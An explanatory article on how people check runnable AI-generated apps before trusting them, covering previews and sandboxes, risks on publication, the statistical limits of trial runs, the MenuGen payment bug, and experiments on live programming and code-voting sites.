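# How users check runnable AI-generated artifacts before trusting them

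## Runnable artifacts, previews and sandboxes

A runnable artifact is a program, app or interactive page that an AI tool writes and the user can run immediately. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all make them, as do specialised app builders such as Replit and Lovable. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, the tool's language model writes the code, and the tool runs it on screen for the user to try. With earlier chatbots, users had to copy the code, install whatever it needed and run it themselves, which deterred most people without programming experience.

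*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a claim by Replit's chief executive that 75% of the company's users never write a line of code. Many of these users presumably have no training or professional experience in programming and can't inspect the code the tool gives them, but they can run it and see whether it seems to work.

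### From a request to a running app

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) asked 19 students to build a household budget app in Replit. The app had to let its user set a monthly budget, split it into categories such as food and rent, enter expenses during the month, and compare spending with the plan. The sample prompts in Replit's *What is the Workspace?* include nearly the same request, "a budget tracker that charts my spending".

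The user types the request into a box, and Replit's AI, Agent, sets up a project, writes the files and starts the program. The screen then shows the conversation next to a live preview, where the user can click and type in the running artifact. When the user enters a food budget of $600 and adds a grocery bill of $45, a bar on the chart moves.

Much of what produces that bar is hidden from the user. The source code is often spread over many files. There may also be a server, which is a program on another computer that receives the entries and sends back answers, and a database that stores them. In its guide to AI Studio, a tool for building apps from prompts, Google describes an AI agent that installs third-party packages as it needs them and can set up a database and a sign-in system without any work from the user. Permissions determine who can open the app, whose records they can read,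 and which devices or accounts the app can reach. The chart can look exactly the same whether the budget is stored in the browser's temporary memory or in a database open to strangers.

### What the current products show

In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, users see the code first. It usually appears in its own block, and they select "Preview" to run it as a web page or chart, according to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT used to open code in a side panel called canvas, which OpenAI removed from its GPT-5.5 models in 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to place working calculators, bill splitters and games directly in its answers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

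For anything larger, OpenAI has a separate feature, Sites, which builds small websites and apps that can have their own database. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, the user describes what they want, gets a private preview, and then deploys the result at a web address. To get a copy of the source code, the user has to ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to export it.

Google's tools show the running app first. According to Google's *Create documents, slides, and web apps in Canvas*, Canvas in the business version of Gemini generates a single web page and displays it live, with the code in a separate read-only view. AI Studio shows the preview on the right of the screen, and the user can view and edit the code in a tab in the same pane.

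Claude's artifacts open in a window beside the conversation. They include documents and slide decks as well as interactive tools, so not all of them can be run. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* gives instructions for viewing the code only of "legacy" artifacts, those made in a chat before 16 September 2026. Replit showed no code by default when Geng and colleagues ran their study. Thorgeirsson and colleagues describe Lovable as a similar service, used mainly for apps with a graphical interface, and cite the company's figure of more than 10 million projects.

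Showing non-programmers the running app first makes sense, because they can't read JavaScript but can see when a button is in the wrong place. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that users can find it easy to evaluate a graphical app's behaviour even when building the app would be slow or hard. This argument is persuasive for layout and buttons, but much less so for the app's calculations, because a wrong total looks no different from a correct one.

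### How a sandbox works

Code from a language model may be unchecked, and running it on one's own computer could delete files or send private data somewhere. Toolmakers therefore run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach or damage. Two sandbox designs are common, and many apps run in both at once.

One kind of sandbox is a restricted browser frame (an "iframe"), which displays one web page inside another. If the framed page comes from a different web address, the browser stops its code from reading the page around it, so a budget app in a preview cannot read the chat next to it or the cookies that keep the user signed in. The surrounding page can add restrictions, such as blocking pop-ups or camera access. In AI Studio, the app's creator lists what the app needs to access, such as the camera, microphone or location, and Google requires an extra acknowledgement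 from viewers before the app can use them.

Network access is the harder part, since many harmless pages load images or program libraries from elsewhere. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT and how do I use it?* warns that a preview's network traffic can simply fetch a picture or can send what the user has typed to a third party. Canvas showed a confirmation prompt before contacting any third party it did not recognize, and business customers had a setting that turned network access off by default. OpenAI's newer code blocks also run in a sandbox and may show a permission request when a preview needs outside resources. Such prompts leave the decision to the user, who may not know what the unfamiliar address is for.

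A frame cannot hold a server or a shared database, so the toolmaker runs these in a remote container. This is an isolated environment on a machine in a data centre, with its own files and limits on memory, processor time and often network access. The program can access the container's files but not the user's. If it deletes everything, the operator can discard the container and start another. AI Studio's apps run in containers on Cloud Run, Google's hosting service. Replit gives the running app a temporary web address and shows the page at that address in a preview panel. A budget app with a server therefore runs on a remote machine while the user views it through a panel in the browser.

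Neither design checks what the program computes. If the budget app adds refunds to the month's spending when it should subtract them, it will still do so when isolated. A sandbox limits the damage code can do while it runs there, but does not test whether the code is right. People use the word "safe" for both containment and correctness, which makes them easy to confuse.

A sandbox also does not contain what an artifact does through services the user has connected. With the user's approval, Claude's artifacts can read from and write to outside services such as Google Calendar and Slack, so a faulty artifact could fill a real calendar with wrong entries. Anthropic reduces the risk by not letting artifacts use any tool that needs approval for each action.

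A sandbox can also make correct code look broken. Legacy Claude artifacts cannot save data until the user publishes them, so a budget app would lose its entries during testing even if its code were correct. A canvas preview could hang on "Installing Packages" because an administrator had turned off network access. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Help me understand data storage in Canvas Preview*, a self-described beginner reported that an app lost its data at every update, and blamed an identifier that changed whenever the session refreshed. All of Gemini's attempts to fix the problem had failed. This is only one person's diagnosis, but it illustrates how hard it is to tell from inside the preview whether the app or its environment is at fault.

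### What changes on publication

A published app has a lasting address, takes input from other people and often handles real records. It may also run as a separate copy from the one in the preview. Google says each deployment from AI Studio creates a corresponding service in Cloud Run, and Replit has a troubleshooting page for apps that work in the preview but behave differently at their public address.

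Visitors' browsers still protect their computers, but the safety of the app's data depends on access rules that the preview never displayed. In the consumer version of Gemini's Canvas, for example, Gemini creates a database when an app needs to keep data, and that database is public if the app shares data between users. According to Google's *Canvas safety and security in Gemini Apps*, anyone with the public link to such an app can view and edit all of its data. If a couple asks for a budget that both can update and then shares it, anyone with the link can read and change it. One partner testing the budget alone in the preview would see no sign of this.

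Other tools restrict access by default. A new ChatGPT Site is open only to its owner and, in a company account, the administrators, until the owner changes the audience. Claude's artifacts also start private, and their creators decide which data is kept separately for each person and which is visible to everyone. However, an unpublished app is not always private. According to Replit's *Development URLs*, anyone with the address can view an unfinished app if its creator has made that address public.

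Mistakes also become harder to undo. Publishing a new version of a Site can change its database before the new version goes live, and if publishing fails, some of those changes may remain. OpenAI warns that restoring an earlier version brings back the code but leaves the database and uploaded files as they are. A bad update to the budget app could damage a year of entries, and rolling back the code would not repair them.

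The toolmakers place responsibility for all this on the person who made the app, who may never have seen any of its code. Google tells AI Studio users that they are responsible for their app's behaviour and all the data it handles. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* makes the owner responsible for complying with data-protection law when a Site processes visitors' personal data. It also bars health records and payment-card data from Sites.

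### The checks open to a user

The easiest check is to try the app. Replit's *Build with Agent* tells users to open the preview and "use it like the person it is for", then to ask whether someone can complete the main action, whether the app works on a phone and whether anything important has broken. These checks mostly cover the common case, meaning typical input. OpenAI's list for Sites covers more edge cases, meaning unusual, invalid or boundary input. It tells users to leave required fields blank, enter invalid information and search for something that is not there. Users also save a sample entry and reload the page to check that the entry is still there, then sign in with a second account to check that it can view only the records it should. The second account matters most for the couple's budget, because it can expose a fault that one person testing alone would never see.

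A user who knows programming can read the code. Geng and colleagues cite earlier research in which some experienced programmers scanned AI-written code for keywords and others examined it in depth. Users who can program can also write tests, which are small programs that give the app a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test could enter a food budget of $600 and a bill of $45, then check that $555 remains. The user can run the test again after every change.

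Users need no skill to ask an AI to check an artifact. ChatGPT's canvas had a button for code review, and Claude has one that copies an error message into the chat for diagnosis, though Anthropic warns that success is not guaranteed. Claude's button appears when something has visibly failed, so it doesn't help with errors such as a wrong total, which produces no error message.

A security scanner is a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness. OpenAI sells one, Codex Security Cloud, which examines code stored on GitHub and prepares fixes for review. It requires repository setup, permissions and billing, and few people with a household budget app will have any of these in place. The user can also pay an expert to check the work, or ask for this as a favour. Some tools test the apps they generate before handing them over.

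A non-programmer can either try the app or rely on an assessment from a person or a machine. Trying the app takes little effort because the preview is already open.

### Vibe coding and reliance

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave this way of working the name "vibe coding" in a Twitter post, describing it as a style of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". In the post, which Geng and colleagues reprint in full, Karpathy described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasting error messages back without comment. When a bug would not go away, Karpathy worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. The code grew beyond what Karpathy could readily follow. Karpathy judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and reported that it "mostly works".

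People have since used the term more loosely. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that some writers apply it to any programming with AI help, while others insist that it means building software without reviewing the code. The narrow sense is the useful one for questions about previews. It means making software by prompting an AI and judging the result mainly by running it, without reading the code.

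Geng and colleagues point out that Karpathy is an expert who ignores the code for convenience and can open and repair it when prompting fails. A non-programmer who vibe codes can't do that, and may well be building something meant to last longer than a weekend.

Users can still misjudge an artifact after trying it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, as when a household plans its month around a budget app that counts refunds as spending. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output or failing to use it, as when someone abandons a sound budget app because the preview lost entries that the published version would have kept.

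## What a successful run can and cannot show

A user who enters a $45 grocery bill in a new budget app and sees $555 left of $600 knows that the app handled that input correctly, but it could still get others wrong. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, which are whole numbers up to about 134 million. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could therefore check only a tiny sample, which might leave out whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

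*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions that accept only a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. In practice, the set also has to be small. A user can check both settings of a switch between dollars and euros, but can't in practice check every case for the amounts box, because it accepts millions of values and the total depends on everything entered before.

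Program size makes this worse. Dijkstra estimated that a program with N parts, each correct with probability p, has roughly a p^N chance of being correct as a whole. For 100 parts that are each 99% likely to be correct, that is about 37%. His remedy was to reason from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, but a non-programmer with a live preview can only give the program inputs and watch what it does.

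### Knowing the right answer

Trying an input only helps if the tester can tell whether the output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine the right output. Mental arithmetic is enough to check the $45 bill but not a mortgage calculator, which the user may have asked for because they couldn't do the sum. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them or if working out the right answer is too hard in practice.

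Practically anyone can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes. Barr and colleagues call the general knowledge used to spot such faults an implicit oracle. For most other faults, the last resort is a person with some knowledge of the subject and informal expectations of how the program should behave.

The time it takes to check a result affects which inputs people try. Barr and colleagues note that arbitrary test data takes longer to check than recognisable data, because the tester first has to understand the situation it represents. A user can check the result for one round number at a glance, but has to work out the total separately after entering thirty bills, two refunds and a purchase in euros. The easiest inputs to check therefore tend to be common cases, which the app is also most likely to get right.

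Metamorphic testing partly gets around this by checking known relationships between outputs. The user may not know the correct mortgage payment, but knows that it should go up if the interest rate does. In the budget app, adding a bill and then deleting it should bring the total back to where it was. Non-programmers can make these checks too. However, a calculator that makes every payment 10% too high would still pass the interest-rate check.

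### How many tries it takes

If a fault appears on a fraction p of the inputs an app will receive, tests on n independent random inputs will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of five tests with a 10% failure rate. All five pass 59% of the time, so the tester has a 41% chance of seeing the fault.

| Share of inputs that show the fault | Chance that ten tries all miss it | Tries needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
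|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Many people would probably test a household app fewer than ten times before using it. Even ten tries usually won't reveal a fault that affects one entry in twenty, but someone who enters twenty expenses a week would typically run into it in the first week.

These figures depend on each try being a random draw from the inputs of real use, independent of the other tries. Someone clicking around a preview rarely tests like that. Entering ten grocery bills between $20 and $60 is nearly the same as repeating one test ten times. If the app mishandles only refunds, p is zero for those tries, and no number of grocery bills will reveal the bug, even if refunds make up 5% of what the household will eventually enter.

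Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how the inputs that make a system fail can cluster together, so a system may run without trouble for a long time, then reach a cluster and fail repeatedly. Salako and Zhao also found that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence after a perfect record than after a record with a few failures. This is because an unbroken run of passes may mean that the software is reliable, or that the runs are so alike that one pass makes the next almost inevitable. They used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and had nuclear plants and self-driving cars in mind, so their numbers don't apply to budget apps, but repeated successful runs of a budget app are ambiguous in the same way.

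Deliberately chosen inputs can expose faults in far fewer tries than random ones, although thinking of the right case is difficult. A user who thinks of refunds needs one try to expose the refund fault, whereas a user making random entries would need 59 for a 95% chance. OpenAI's advice to leave required fields blank and enter invalid information is therefore more useful than the few minutes it takes would suggest.

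### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a pass justifies. Let c be the user's confidence that the artifact is correct before trying it, a the share of correct artifacts that pass the trial, and b the share of defective artifacts that pass. After a pass, the justified confidence is:

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

Suppose that 60 out of 100 apps are correct and always pass. If defective apps pass a common-case trial 90% of the time, 36 of the 40 defective apps also pass. Of the 96 passing apps, 60 are correct, so a pass raises the user's confidence that an app is correct from 60% to only 62.5%. If defective apps pass a harder trial 30% of the time, only 12 of them pass, and confidence rises to about 83%.

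Repeating similar trials can make a user overconfident. In the same calculation, if ten common-case trials were independent, a defective app would pass all of them only 35% of the time, and ten passes would justify 81% confidence. If all ten trials exercise the same code in the same way, confidence should stay at 62.5%. A user who treats them as independent would be almost 19 percentage points too confident.

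A failure in this example would prove the app defective, because correct apps always pass. Real previews are less reliable. A sandbox can make correct code fail, as the canvas preview that hung on "Installing Packages" showed. This puts a, the share of correct apps that pass, below 100%, so a failed trial is weaker evidence of a defect than it is in the example.

A defective app may still work the next time it is used, so a user can have good reason to expect it to work tomorrow but not to rely on it for a year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) calculates the chance of failure on a given use by multiplying the chance that the program is faulty by the chance that a faulty program fails on that use. After the easy trial, 37.5% of the passing apps are defective. If a defective app mishandles 5% of entries, the next entry has a 1.9% chance of going wrong. Over 300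 entries, a defective app will almost certainly get something wrong, so the user's overall risk is close to 37.5%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a general form of this result for software that has not yet failed. As the number of future uses grows, a cautious estimate of the chance that all of them succeed falls towards the chance that the software has no faults.

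### Four classes of error

The share of defective artifacts that pass a trial depends heavily on what is wrong with them.

A visible error is one that anyone sees in ordinary use, such as a crash or an "Add expense" button that does nothing when clicked. Trying the app is an excellent way to find these errors, which can be common. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Ricca and Tonella in which a search for faults such as navigation problems and inconsistent links found anomalies and execution failures in 60% of web applications.

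An input-dependent error appears only on particular inputs or sequences of actions. The budget app might read "1200" correctly but read "1,200" as 1 because it stops at the comma. Users will probably notice such an absurd result, but only if they type a comma.

An error of meaning produces a plausible but wrong result, which only someone who knows what the right result would be will notice. For example, the app might calculate "average monthly spending" by dividing the year's total by twelve, although the household has entered only five months. The wrong figure is on the screen throughout the trial, but more clicking will not expose it unless the user also does the division or finds the figure suspiciously low.

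An error outside the preview is a fault that ordinary use of the preview cannot show, such as the missing access control that let any stranger with the link edit the couple's shared budget. Artifacts with this kind of error pass the trial about as often as correct ones, which makes a and b equal in the formula above, so a pass does not change the justified confidence.

Some errors belong to more than one class. In the app that counts refunds as spending, the fault has no visible effect until the user enters a refund, and even then the wrong total may look reasonable. To catch the error, the user has to enter a refund and know what the total should be.

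### The MenuGen payment bug

MenuGen is an app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, Karpathy reports building it with Claude and the AI code editor Cursor, which together wrote all of the code. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment company. To credit a purchase, the AI's code looked for an account with the same email address as the payment.

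A customer who signed in with one email address and paid with another might have received no credits. Karpathy noticed the flaw while setting up payments, before launching the app. He pointed it out to Claude, which rewrote the code to attach a unique user ID to each payment.

A quick trial would very likely have missed this bug. A developer who signs in and pays with the same address sees the credits arrive and has good reason to think payments work. If one customer in twenty paid with a different address from the one they signed in with, purchases by 59 randomly chosen customers would have a 95% chance of exposing the bug, while 59 purchases by the same developer with the same address would have none.

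Karpathy found the bug by watching what the AI was doing, although he had little experience of web development and admitted to not really knowing how MenuGen worked. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-generated write-up of a talk, returns to the bug as an example of why people still have to supervise coding agents, and describes the email matching as "plausible code, but bad system design". That seems right, but a non-programmer who wondered "what if I pay from my work address?" could have found the problem without reading code by testing it in the preview, provided the preview supported test payments. Few people would think to ask, since nothing on the screen suggests that the app uses email addresses to match payments.

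MenuGen had other faults that a short trial could easily miss. Long menus could take so long to process that the request timed out, a problem Karpathy left for future work. The app also ran on Karpathy's computer but then failed on Vercel, a hosting service, partly because the access keys for outside services were in a local file that never reached the host. When the deployment finally succeeded, Karpathy was surprised to find that Vercel had put the unfinished project, whose code was private, at a public and easily guessed address, which using the local version would not have revealed.

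### Security and real use

One successful run shows that an ordinary feature, such as adding a bill, can work in at least one case. It cannot show that a security requirement is met, because security requirements concern what must never happen. "Nobody else can read my bills" has to hold for every other person, every request they might send and every day the app stays online.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that a single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password is safe.

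Failure rates measured with random inputs are also unreliable when an attacker chooses the inputs. A fault that shows on one request in a billion is harmless if requests arrive at random, but an attacker who knows what to look for can send exactly that request.

Users can still test specific security goals, for example with the second-account check that OpenAI recommends. They have found a serious fault if the second account can see too much, but otherwise they have ruled out only one way to get unauthorized access. Herley's argument is also a reason to avoid excessive caution. Nobody can disprove a claim that a precaution is necessary for security, so lists of precautions tend to grow without anyone being able to show which items are useless. Every check an expert might recommend therefore isn't justified just because a preview can't prove an app secure.

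Previews also hide some problems because they differ from real use. Barr and colleagues note that a test's result depends on settings, database contents, device states and resource limits as well as what the tester types. In a preview, most of these have convenient values.

A trial run usually has one user, so it does not test what happens when two people edit the same budget at once. That user is the owner, who is entitled to see every record, so an app with no access rules looks the same as one with correct rules. The data is a handful of invented entries, and a page that loads instantly with eight expenses may be unusable with eight thousand. A trial on the 14th of the month will not show whether the app starts a new budget on the 1st, and the user may not think to test that.

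### Measuring the illusion of verification

None of this shows that previews mislead people. A user who tries an app for two minutes can reasonably become very slightly more confident in it. If their confidence rises more than the check's power to reveal errors justifies, they have an illusion of verification. The size of the illusion is their confidence afterward minus the confidence that Bayes' rule gives, starting from what they believed before the trial.

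In the example above, a user who starts at 60% should be at 62.5% after an easy pass. If the user reports 85%, the illusion is 22.5 points. Another user might start at 90% and report 91% after the same pass. Bayes' rule gives 90.9%, so the trial created almost no illusion. This user is badly overconfident if only 60% of such apps are correct, but was already overconfident before opening the preview. Studies that measure confidence only at the end can't distinguish these two users.

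To calculate the justified figure, researchers need artifacts with known faults, so that they can count how many defective ones pass users' own trials. This count should include artifacts whose errors appeared on the screen but went unnoticed, because a check's effectiveness depends on the person carrying it out. Asking people how confident they are before they try the artifact may make them more careful, so a better design also randomly assigns people either to try it or to judge it without running it, for instance from the code and a description.

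The two rates that matter most are how often people accept correct artifacts and how often they accept wrong ones (the false positive rate). Suppose people without a preview accept 70% of correct artifacts and 40% of wrong ones. If the rates with a preview are 90% and 20%, the preview has clearly helped. If they are 70% and 60%, it has misled people. If they are 90% and 60%, both have risen by 20 points, which suggests that the preview made people more willing to accept artifacts without making them much better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many artifacts are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does.

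People could achieve a low false positive rate by rejecting everything, so a low rate alone doesn't show that previews help. If previews help, people should also become more confident about correct artifacts and less confident about wrong ones. The clearest sign of an illusion would be a large rise in confidence about wrong artifacts that passed an easy trial, especially if people then skipped checks they would otherwise have made.

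The results also need to be reported separately for each class of error, because previews would look excellent in an experiment that planted only dead buttons and worthless in one that planted only missing access rules.

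## Experiments in which people could run the code

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how well non-programmers with and without a live preview can tell correct AI-written apps from wrong ones. The closest controlled evidence comes from people who could program. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge AI-written code better when they can see what it does at every step as well as its final output.

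### Live values and an ordinary Run button

In live programming, the editor runs the program continuously and displays the values of its variables beside each line. Ferdowsi and colleagues built two versions of a Python editor with an AI assistant and randomly assigned 17 people to them. Eight people had live values, and nine had an ordinary Run button that showed the program's output in a panel. To see anything else, the second group had to add a print statement and run the program again. Fifteen of the participants were students, two were professional engineers, and all used Python at least occasionally.

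Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and all of them saw the same five AI suggestions for each task. In the Bigram task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, returning the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. In the Pandas task, named after a Python library for working with tables, the program had to calculate statistics about dogs of three sizes and fill in missing values with the average for dogs of the same size. Two of the five suggestions were correct.

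The researchers compared what participants believed about their code with whether it was correct. Participants who correctly identified a fault but ran out of time while fixing it still counted as successes.

| Outcome | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram: submitted a correct solution | 4 | 4 |
| Bigram: found the fault but ran out of time fixing it | 4 | 2 |
| Bigram: submitted a wrong solution without noticing | 0 | 3 |
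| Pandas: judged the suggestions correctly | 8 | 6 |
| Pandas: ran out of time before reaching a judgment | 0 | 3 |

All six failures were in the Run-button group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .206 for each task). Even if live values made no difference, three failures on a task among 17 people would all occur in the same group about 21% of the time.

One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. All five were among the nine people with the Run button, and none of the eight people with live values failed. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the paper doesn't report this comparison, which combines two different kinds of failure and was chosen after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Live values may well have helped, but 17 people are too few to establish that.

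### The tie that three people missed

The three people who submitted wrong Bigram solutions all chose code that was mostly correct but did not resolve ties alphabetically. One of them never ran it. The other two each ran a single suggestion on the sample text, which contained a tie, so the wrong answer appeared on their screens. It looked as plausible as the right one, and the most common pair in the text was hard to find by eye. They didn't run other suggestions that returned different answers, which could have alerted them to the mistake.

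One of the two also trusted a comment, which is a note in the code for human readers. The suggestion began with a comment that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code didn't do this. The participant gave "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason for choosing the suggestion. A language model writes the comments as well as the code, so a comment can match the user's request when the code does not. The summary that a chatbot puts next to a finished app can be wrong in the same way.

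Like the budget app's refund bug, this fault can be caught only by someone who has the right input and knows what the result should be. The researchers had supplied the input. Live values made the correct result easier to work out, and five of the eight people who had them found the fault by noticing that several pairs had the same count. The other three wrote their own test cases or read the code. In the Run-button group, only one person found the fault from intermediate values.

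The three people who failed the Pandas task all tried to run the code but found it laborious. One ran several suggestions without adding print statements, so they saw output only from the one that already ended with a print statement. Another added a print statement to every suggestion, then lost track of the results and told the researchers, "I forgot which ones looked decent." The third printed fragments of different suggestions to combine them, and ran out of time.

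Ferdowsi and colleagues classify these three cases as under-reliance because the participants failed to validate correct suggestions that were available to them. That label seems too strong, since the participants might have succeeded with five more minutes. The cases are better evidence that running code can be tedious than that people reject good code. Participants with live values also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration in the Pandas task, but not in the Bigram task.

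### Confidence in the result

Live values did not make people more confident. After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that their code was correct on inputs they had seen and on inputs they had not. In the Pandas task, the median answers were the same in both groups, "Agree" for seen inputs and "Neutral" for unseen ones. In the Bigram task, the live-values group had those same medians, while the Run-button group's medians were "Strongly Agree" and "Agree". Neither Bigram difference was significant (p = .097 and p = .201).

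If anything, people who saw more of the program's behaviour were less sure of it. One likely reason is that half of the live-values group ran out of time on Bigram knowing that their code was still wrong. The ratings are group medians, so they don't show how confident the three people with wrong solutions were. Because participants gave ratings only at the end, the experiment can't show whether running the code raised their confidence too much.

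### How far the result applies to app previews

Both groups could run the code, so the experiment compared two ways of running it and did not test the effect of being able to run it at all. The participants could also read and change Python code and add print statements, which non-programmers can't do. The suggestions came from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Today's models would probably solve both tasks easily, and the errors they still make may be harder to spot.

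Like live programming, an app preview shows the result without any effort from the user, but it usually leaves out the intermediate values. If a non-programmer asked for an app that finds the most common letter pair, the preview might show a text box and a two-letter answer, with no counts. In this respect, it would be closer to the Run button; three of nine programmers who used that button accepted a wrong program. The user could ask the AI to display the counts too, but would first have to suspect that they mattered.

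The extra values may matter less when the output is a picture. In a third task with the AI assistant, some participants drew a chart. Those with live values spent 8.1% of their time in the suggestion panel, and those with the Run button spent 8.7%. In the Pandas task, the shares were 14% and 30%. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the finished chart already showed what each line of code did. This fits the view that previews are good for checking layout, but only about half of the 17 participants did the chart task.

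Participants also checked differently depending on how they expected to use the program. They spent more time reading the code in Bigram, which they thought had to work on any text, than in Pandas, which they thought had to work only on the table in front of them. This is sensible, because someone who needs one chart of last month's spending can just check that chart, while an app for the whole year also has to handle future entries.

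### Whether people run the code at all

A preview could help just by getting people to run code they would otherwise accept without trying. Ferdowsi and colleagues review earlier studies which found that programmers with AI assistants skim code more often than they run it, because running it takes longer and interrupts their work. Ferdowsi's team attributes all six failures in its own experiment to the effort of running code and inspecting what it does.

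This explanation fits the Pandas failures well but is less convincing for Bigram. One participant never clicked the available Run button, and two others stopped after trying one suggestion. Clicking again would have taken almost no effort. The hard part was comparing results and working out which one was right, which users still have to do themselves when they have a preview.

Beginners often run AI-written code when running it is easy. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analysed logs from 33 beginners aged 10 to 17 who were learning Python on a website with a built-in AI code generator. They used the generator 1,666 times and tested the resulting code in 1,005 cases (60%). They did not run it in 485 cases, and the published counts do not make clear what happened in the other 176.

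Many of the 485 cases were harmless. Learners deleted the code in 65 of them and went on to generate the next part of the program in 166. In 63 cases, about 4% of all uses, learners submitted the code as a final answer without ever running it. The rate was similar in the 400 tasks where learners pasted in the task description and submitted the result with no coding of their own. They skipped the test in 17 of these.

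The stakes were low, because remote instructors graded every submission and 81% of the generated code had no identifiable problem. The logs also don't record whether a learner who didn't run the code had read it carefully. Judging by the logs, though, failing to run the code at all seems to be a fairly small part of the problem when a Run button is available.

Running the code was not always enough to check it. In one task, the program had to generate a random number and count its digits. The AI's code displayed the count but not the number, so learners could not tell from running it whether the count was right. Of the 11 learners who had simply pasted in the task description, only two managed to add a line that displayed the number. In another case, the AI produced only comments. The learner ran them, saw no output and submitted them anyway.

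### Votes on programs that people can run

Many more people have tried AI-written programs on websites that rank AI models. On the site described in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a user types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both side by side. The user tries them and votes for the better one. The researchers argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably. They give the example of two photo galleries whose code looks equally reasonable, although one gallery is obviously better on screen.

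That is plausible for a photo gallery, but the study had no comparison group of people who voted without running the programs. The 4,731 filtered votes therefore can't show whether running the code changed or improved people's judgments.

Zhuo and colleagues did make this comparison with AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the program's output and screenshots as well. Thirteen became more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, while one of the two exceptions, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. However, the voters had seen the programs running, so a judge with screenshots would match their votes better even if an attractive screen had misled both the judge and the voters.

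In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents click and type in the running apps. As a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched human preferences 65.6% of the time with code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with a record of the interaction. For another judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, the differences were not significant.

Chi's team also tested AI judges on whether particular features of AI-written games worked, which is closer to testing correctness. Accuracy rose from 77.0% with code alone to 81.6% with interaction. The gain is modest, especially as 323 of the 412 features were broken, so a judge that always answered "broken" would have been right 78% of the time. The team found the broken features in users' complaints, such as a character falling through the platforms, so the test covered faults that players had already noticed and can't show how many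 they had missed.

### How long people try, and whether they agree

Voters usually decided quickly. In 72% of the 5,557 sessions that Zhuo and colleagues analysed, they interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than two minutes. They clicked about six times on average in apps built with React, the site's most common framework. By contrast, the human testers in *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), who could use the apps but not see their code, followed scripts that averaged 78 steps per app.

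Six clicks may be enough to decide which of two apps looks better, but they test very little of what an app does. These voters had little at stake, so people would presumably spend longer on an app they meant to use. But developers can use such votes to train models, and training a model to make apps that people like after 30 seconds may not teach it to make apps that work correctly.

In one test, people who spent longer trying the code reached similar verdicts. Zhuo's team asked two experienced programmers to judge 470 of the comparisons again, with up to ten minutes for each. The programmers agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time.

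*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement on a similar site for web apps. Two experts tried 100 pairs of running apps and agreed with each other in 65% of cases and with the original voters in only 53%. Most of the disagreement was over whether either app was better, and leaving out ties raised the figures to 91% and 77%. Annotators who had a checklist of yes-or-no tests for each app agreed with each other about 90% of the time, even with ties included.

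A checklist makes people more consistent, which is a reason for interfaces to propose tests. It doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because two people who follow the same list will both miss a fault that isn't on it.

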